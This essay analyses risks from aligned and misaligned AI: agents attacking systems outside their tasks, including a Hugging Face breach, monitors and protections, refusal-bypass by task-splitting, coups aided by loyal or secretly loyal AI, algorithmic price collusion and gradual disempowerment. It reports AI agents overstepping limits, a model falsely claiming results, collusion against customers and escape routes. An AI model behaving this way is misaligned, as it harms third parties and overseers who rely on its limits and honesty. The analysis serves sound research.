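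A new model can also be more dangerous than an old one because it is more capable, even if it is no less aligned. Suppose each model tries to attack a software supplier in 30 per cent of runs, though its task doesn't call for it. If the old model succeeds in 20 per cent of its attempts and the new one in 90 per cent, they complete attacks in 6 and 27 per cent of runs respectively. The new model is then more than four times as dangerous to the people who rely on the software.

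Some evidence suggests that alignment is improving by the measures developers use. Anthropic had rated Mythos Preview, an earlier model in the same line as Mythos 5, as the best-aligned model it had released. Its production models also behaved better than the deliberately mistrained one in the same simulations. Anthropic credits this partly to the checks it introduced in the spring, but accepts that gaps in them may have contributed to its July incidents. Models with good average scores can still have rare, serious failures, especially in situations the tests don't cover.

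### Would it happen outside a test?

The agents in these incidents lacked many of the protections that customers' agents have. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of how often a model compromises systems outside its task while working on ExploitGym. In preliminary experiments, giving the model the instructions and surrounding software that OpenAI provides to customers could cut this rate by a factor of more than 100. Customers can also use a second model to review risky actions before they happen, and OpenAI found that it would have flagged most of the dangerous ones.

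Even a hundredth of the original rate could mean many incidents if people use agents often enough. But most customers don't ask for cyberattacks, so the real rate is probably far lower.

The improvement also comes from the instructions and software around the model, not from a change in the model itself. This suggests that the model will usually stay within limits that someone spells out, which is encouraging. But the instructions and software offer no protection when a developer runs the model without them, as OpenAI did in July, or when someone steals the model.

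The most capable models run with the fewest protections during developers' own research. OpenAI is now extending its monitoring to training and testing, and wants to apply its alignment standards to experimental models it will never release. It says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But OpenAI designed that monitor with hindsight, and the next agents may misbehave in a way it wasn't built to recognise.

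## Can AI systems that serve their users faithfully still harm others?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were disobeying OpenAI. But an AI system can also do harm while doing exactly what its principal wants. The principal may have harmful aims, like a dictator who wants to watch every citizen. Or many principals may have ordinary aims, such as finding a job or making a profit, and harm may result when all their systems pursue those aims at once. Better alignment makes the dictator's system more dangerous, but its effect is harder to predict when everyone has a loyal system.

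### What if the principal is the danger?

Guest and colleagues call the dictator's case the bad principal problem. Alignment makes a totalitarian government's AI systems do more of what it asks. It also makes them less likely to cause an accident that harms the government itself, so the government has less reason to hold back from using them.

Alignment with the developer can stop customers from misusing a model, but it protects nobody if the developer has harmful aims. It also doesn't protect against someone who steals or downloads the model, because they can retrain it. In 2023, removing most of a language model's safety training took a few hundred dollars and consumer-grade computers.

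An early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had trained only to be helpful, shows how much serving the user can differ from serving the developer. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow down AI, the model suggested assassinating leaders of the field, named them, and gave its reasons for each. Guest and colleagues note that this version was in some sense more aligned than the GPT-4 that OpenAI released, but in a way that made misuse more likely.

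Refusals can also fail when a user lies about the purpose of a task. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The group got round Claude's safety training by splitting the operation into small tasks that looked harmless and claiming to work for a company that tests security. Some security researchers complained that the report gave too little technical detail for others to check its claims.

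Claude was trying to help the customer it had been led to expect, so the misuse was by a user, not the developer. It also sometimes claimed to have found working passwords when it hadn't, so the spies had to check its results. Training a model not to make things up helps honest customers, but it would also have spared the spies some of that checking.

### Could loyal AI help a small group seize power?

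In 2025, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar gave a four-step argument that a small group could use AI to seize control of a country.

1. Seizing and holding power has always taken the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse.
2. AI systems may become able to do those people's work, including planning, hacking, administration and eventually fighting.
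3. A few people may control those systems.
4. Those few could then take power even if almost everyone else objected.

The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Suppose a coup needs 20 commanders to obey, and each has a 10 per cent chance of refusing. If they decide independently, the chance that all 20 obey is about 12 per cent. If obedient AI systems replace 18 of them, the chance that the other two both obey is 81 per cent. Real commanders watch one another before deciding, so their decisions aren't independent, but replacing them with obedient AI would still leave fewer people able to stop a coup by refusing.

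Davidson and his co-authors describe three ways in which a few people could gain this control. A head of state could insist on military systems that openly obey no one else. Someone who helps build the systems could give them a secret loyalty, which the systems might pass on when they train their successors. Or the leaders of an AI company could keep its most capable models to themselves and use them to plan in ways nobody else could match.

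The second step is the most doubtful in the near term, because armies adopt new technology slowly and plotters would still need people or machines to occupy the buildings. The third step is weaker if courts, legislatures and rival agencies have similar AI systems, which might help them notice a plot early. Plotters would then need a large lead in AI, and might have one only briefly.

The AI itself would also pose a great risk to the plotters. A commenter on the argument pointed out that the plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power and couldn't easily use people to monitor those systems. A misaligned system would have an excellent opportunity to take power for itself. Careful plotters would therefore wait until they were confident that their systems were loyal. Alignment research shortens that wait, but it also protects everyone from reckless plotters whose systems would otherwise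 escape their control.

### Can coordination tools help conspirators?

Plotters who can't replace everyone with AI still need to find allies. Forethought, which proposed many of the coordination tools described earlier, concedes that confidential tools in particular could help companies fix prices, criminals organise and officers plot coups.

Suppose several generals secretly want to overthrow their president. None dares say so, because the first colleague he approaches might report him. A confidential AI mediator could ask each general whether he would join if at least ten others did, and reveal the names only if enough of them said yes. AI companies could use the same procedure to find out whether they would all accept a pause. The president could defend himself by telling loyal generals to say yes and report the others, but only if he knows the mediator exists.

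Criminals may gain more from some of these tools than honest businesses do. A shop can sue a supplier that takes its money and delivers nothing, but a drug gang can't. An AI arbitrator that held both sides' money until the delivery arrived would give gangs some of the protection that courts already give shops. Tools that make promises binding could also make extortionists' threats more credible.

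However, small groups with a clear shared interest already organise more easily than the general public, and tools that let millions of people organise easily could reduce that advantage. Researchers at Forethought also expect somebody to build these tools whatever they themselves do, and think some versions are worth speeding up because society needs to coordinate too, including against criminals and plotters. They still consider the balance of benefits and harms an open question.

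### Do AI sellers need to conspire?

AI agents may keep prices high without any conspiracy. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) had two agents set prices for competing sellers. They told each agent to maximise its firm's long-term profit, but didn't mention collusion, retaliation or price wars, or reveal that its rival was a computer. The agents could communicate only through the prices they set, yet they quickly settled on prices well above the competitive level. Agents running on GPT-5.2 did the same in an August 2026 update of the study.

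The wording of the instructions affected profits. One version repeated that long-term profit was what mattered, and another mentioned that a lower price could increase sales. Both led to high prices, but the first brought in almost as much profit as a monopoly would. A shopkeeper could easily choose the more harmful wording without realising it.

Fish and colleagues investigated why prices stayed high by resetting the simulation to an earlier point and replacing an agent's written reasoning with a passage about avoiding price wars. Prices then rose substantially, so concern about price wars seems to be part of the cause.

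This concern makes sense for a seller that thinks ahead. Suppose two shops sell similar lamps that cost them $1 each. If a shop charges *p* and its rival charges *r*, it sells 10 − 2*p* + *r* lamps a day. If each shop sets its most profitable price given the other's price, both charge $4. A single owner maximizing the shops' combined profit would charge $5.50 at both. The table shows one shop's daily profit at these two prices.

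| | Rival charges $5.50 | Rival charges $4 |
|---|---|---|
| Shop charges $5.50 | $20.25 | $13.50 |
| Shop charges $4 | $22.50 | $18.00 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma between the shops. A shop that undercuts its rival gains $2.25 today. But if the rival responds by charging $4 from then on, the shop loses $2.25 on every later day. If it values each day's profit at least half as much as the previous day's, it does best to keep the high price, even if the shops never communicate.

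The high price lasts only if both shops care about the future and can see when the other has undercut them. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested both conditions in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, using agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an openly available reasoning model. They made agents patient or impatient by telling them to maximise profit over longer or shorter periods, and limited what some agents could see of their rivals' past prices.

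| Sellers | Average price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | About 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient and one impatient agent | 10% |
| Two agents, one with less data on its rival's prices | 7% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

Adding a third seller made things worse for customers, although the agents took longer to settle on a price. Giving one seller a smaller model barely helped customers, because the larger model led on price and the smaller one followed. Pairing a language model with an older kind of learning algorithm helped much more, leaving prices only 2 to 8 per cent above the competitive level. But Fish and colleagues found that high prices survived when firms used different pricing algorithms, so it isn't clear how much a variety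 of algorithms protects customers.

Agents can also avoid competing by specialising. In *Strategic Collusion of LLM Agents* (2024), agents that could sell several products divided the markets among themselves.

Real markets provide some evidence, though it comes from older pricing software. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) describes a study of German petrol stations with a single local rival. Profit margins rose after both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. Airlines, including Delta, have begun to use generative AI in pricing.

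Competition law generally requires an agreement between firms, so it may not cover two AI agents that never communicated. The US Department of Justice has warned companies not to rely on this possible gap. Daniel Glad, a department official, said in 2026 that blaming the model does not count as compliance.

The pricing agents served their principals well, but customers paid higher prices. The agents gave up immediate gains to keep the other side cooperating, and responded if it stopped. States would want much the same behaviour from AI delegates carrying out an arms agreement, so a developer that trained it out of its models might make them worse at keeping treaties. The behaviour is harmful in the pricing case because the sellers cooperate at the expense of people outside the arrangement.

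### What if everyone has a loyal agent?

The sellers in the pricing experiments gained, but users don't always benefit. Critch's claim that strengthening everyone's individual agency needn't make society safer also covers cases where the users themselves end up no better off.

AI agents can each do what their users want and still leave all of those users worse off than if nobody had an agent. Suppose 1,000 people are looking for work and 1,000 employers have one vacancy each. Each person sends 20 applications, so each employer receives 20 on average. Then everyone gets an AI agent and uses it to send 200 applications. Employers now receive 200 each on average and have to buy AI systems to read them. There are no more jobs than before, so the average applicant's chances haven't improved, but anyone who goes back to sending 20 while the others send 200 is much less likely to be hired than they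 are.

Critch expects loyal AI systems to make all of society more complicated in this way. People might lose the ability to follow important events or hold the economy accountable for their wellbeing. Much would happen too quickly for people to monitor, so they would need algorithms to govern other algorithms. They could instead agree to adopt AI more slowly, but he doubts that existing laws and customs are good enough for that. He also expects powerful systems to cause conflict if outsiders can't tell what the systems are doing or whether it is fair.

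Christiano replied that AI systems could represent people's interest in understanding and changing society, and that building such systems is itself an alignment problem. An agent that served a job seeker's wider interests could tell her that mass applications benefit nobody overall and help her campaign for a limit on them. This answers part of Critch's concern, but a loyal agent would keep sending 200 applications until the limit came into force, because she would lose out if it stopped before the others did. Better representation makes the limit easier to achieve, but the job seekers still have to agree on it.

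Critch thought it unwise to build a perfectly loyal system and hope the system would realize that its user needed it to be fairer and more transparent.

Another participant in the discussion suggested that studying how AI agents behave in groups might reveal a specific kind of harm that a specific regulation could prevent. The later pricing experiments, for example, suggest that regulators should look at whether competing sellers share data and use the same kind of software.

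### Could people gradually lose control without a coup?

In 2025, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argued in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose control of their future even if no AI system or human group tried to seize power.

People influence the economy, culture and government partly through deliberate choices, such as how they vote and what they buy, and partly because institutions need them. Companies need workers, governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and a culture needs people to create and spread ideas. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, institutions will have less reason to serve people's interests. Each replacement may be sensible on its own, and a company or country that refuses may fall behind its competitors.

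For example, suppose a government gets 60 per cent of its revenue from taxes on wages. A general strike that stops all wages for a month costs it 5 per cent of its annual revenue. If AI does most of the work and wage taxes provide only 10 per cent of revenue, the same strike costs it less than 1 per cent. The citizens can still vote, but they have lost one means of pressing the government to meet their demands.

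Kulveit and colleagues think that if people lost influence in one area, they would lose it faster in others. Companies that no longer need workers could spend their profits on lobbying for laws that suit them, or on media that make the change seem desirable. By the time most people objected, they might not have enough influence left to reverse it.

One response is that people would still own the AI systems and could order them to stop. Loyal systems could also warn their owners about what was happening. But each owner would be in the job seeker's position, because an owner who acted alone on the warning would end up worse off. Ownership also depends on a government that enforces it, and most people own little that would give them a say in how companies use AI.

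Another response is that governments can choose to look after people they don't need. Oil-rich states offer an imperfect test of this, since they too can raise money without taxing their citizens much. Many have corrupt or repressive governments, and Luke Drago coined the term "intelligence curse" for the possibility that AI will have the same effect everywhere. But Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil, and it has used the proceeds to benefit its whole population. This suggests that institutions can survive the change if they are already strong, though Norway still needed its people to work.

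An AI system that does what its owner intends will benefit everyone only if the owner wants it to. Some people argue that it wouldn't matter whether people kept control, because aligned AI would run the economy for everyone's benefit, but they are using "alignment" in the broader sense of serving human values.

The argument is still mostly theoretical. Nobody has a good measure of how much influence people have over their institutions, and Kulveit and colleagues recommend developing one.

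### Would wider access and more openness help?

Giving many people access to powerful AI makes it harder for one group to dominate the rest. Davidson and his co-authors want AI companies to share their most powerful capabilities with several parties that can check one another, instead of leaving them to a few executives. Releasing a model's weights to everyone would spread access further, but it would also let criminals remove the safeguards. It might not spread power evenly either, because whoever had the most computers could run the most copies. Guest and colleagues prefer to give the public access while the developer keeps the weights, but the developer remains the principal that everyone has to trust.

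Giving more people access to AI doesn't solve the problem of many principals, and may make it worse. The job seekers were in trouble because they all had agents, and margins at the German petrol stations rose only after both rivals had adopted the software.

Whether openness helps also depends on who can see what. A company could let outsiders examine its models for secret loyalties and keep records of how its staff use them. Citizens could use AI to monitor public institutions without seeing every confidential document. But openness between competitors can harm customers. In the experiments by Keppo and colleagues, prices were much closer to the competitive level when one seller could see less of its rival's past prices. Regulators may therefore want to see sellers' data while limiting how much sellers can see of each other's.

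### Can refusals stop a harmful principal?

Davidson and his co-authors also want developers to train AI systems to refuse to help with coups, and want governments to require military systems to obey the law rather than a particular leader. AI systems could then refuse orders to support a coup, as some Soviet troops did in 1991. These measures would deliberately make the systems less loyal to whoever gives the orders.

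An outsider would have to keep checking that nobody had removed the refusals, as with a promise to a rival state. It may also be unclear which orders are unlawful. In a constitutional crisis, two politicians may each claim to be the rightful president, and an army of AI systems that all reached the same conclusion could settle the dispute at once. Human soldiers would probably disagree, which might give politicians time to negotiate but could also start a civil war.

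Refusals are less useful when no single request is harmful. Instructions such as "maximise long-term profit" or "apply for these jobs" contain nothing an agent would recognise as dangerous. Telling agents not to collude may help with pricing, since Keppo and colleagues found that agents using GPT-5-mini responded to this instruction. But a seller that profits from high prices has little reason to give that instruction unless a regulator requires it.

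Guest and colleagues would also use licensing and limits on computing power to stop some harmful principals earlier. These measures could work against a criminal organisation or a reckless company. They don't help if the harmful principal is the government that issues the licences, although other countries could still refuse to sell it chips.

### Tools that favour defenders

Some protections work whoever the attacker is. Software companies can repair weaknesses before spies find them, and police can make misuse riskier by prosecuting it. Guest and colleagues recommend both. AI can help with the repairs, but a system that finds weaknesses for a defender can also find them for an attacker, so it matters who gets it first and how quickly defenders act.

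Forethought applies the same idea to coordination. It wants developers to concentrate on tools that are hard to abuse, such as systems that help a group make decisions in the open. It also proposes software that checks a constitution, treaty or company charter for exploitable rules. The software might find, for example, that a president could postpone an election indefinitely by renewing a state of emergency every month. If everyone has the software, the public can demand a change before anyone uses the loophole, but the president's advisers could use it to keep the president in power if nobody else had the software.

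Helping a whole country deliberate is less profitable than helping companies negotiate, and running such a process for millions of people could need a lot of computing power. Forethought therefore expects wealthy groups to benefit first unless developers and funders make a special effort to help the public. Even with that effort, finding a loophole is only the first step towards closing it. A president can exploit a loophole alone, but closing it may take a vote of parliament, and some members may want to keep it.
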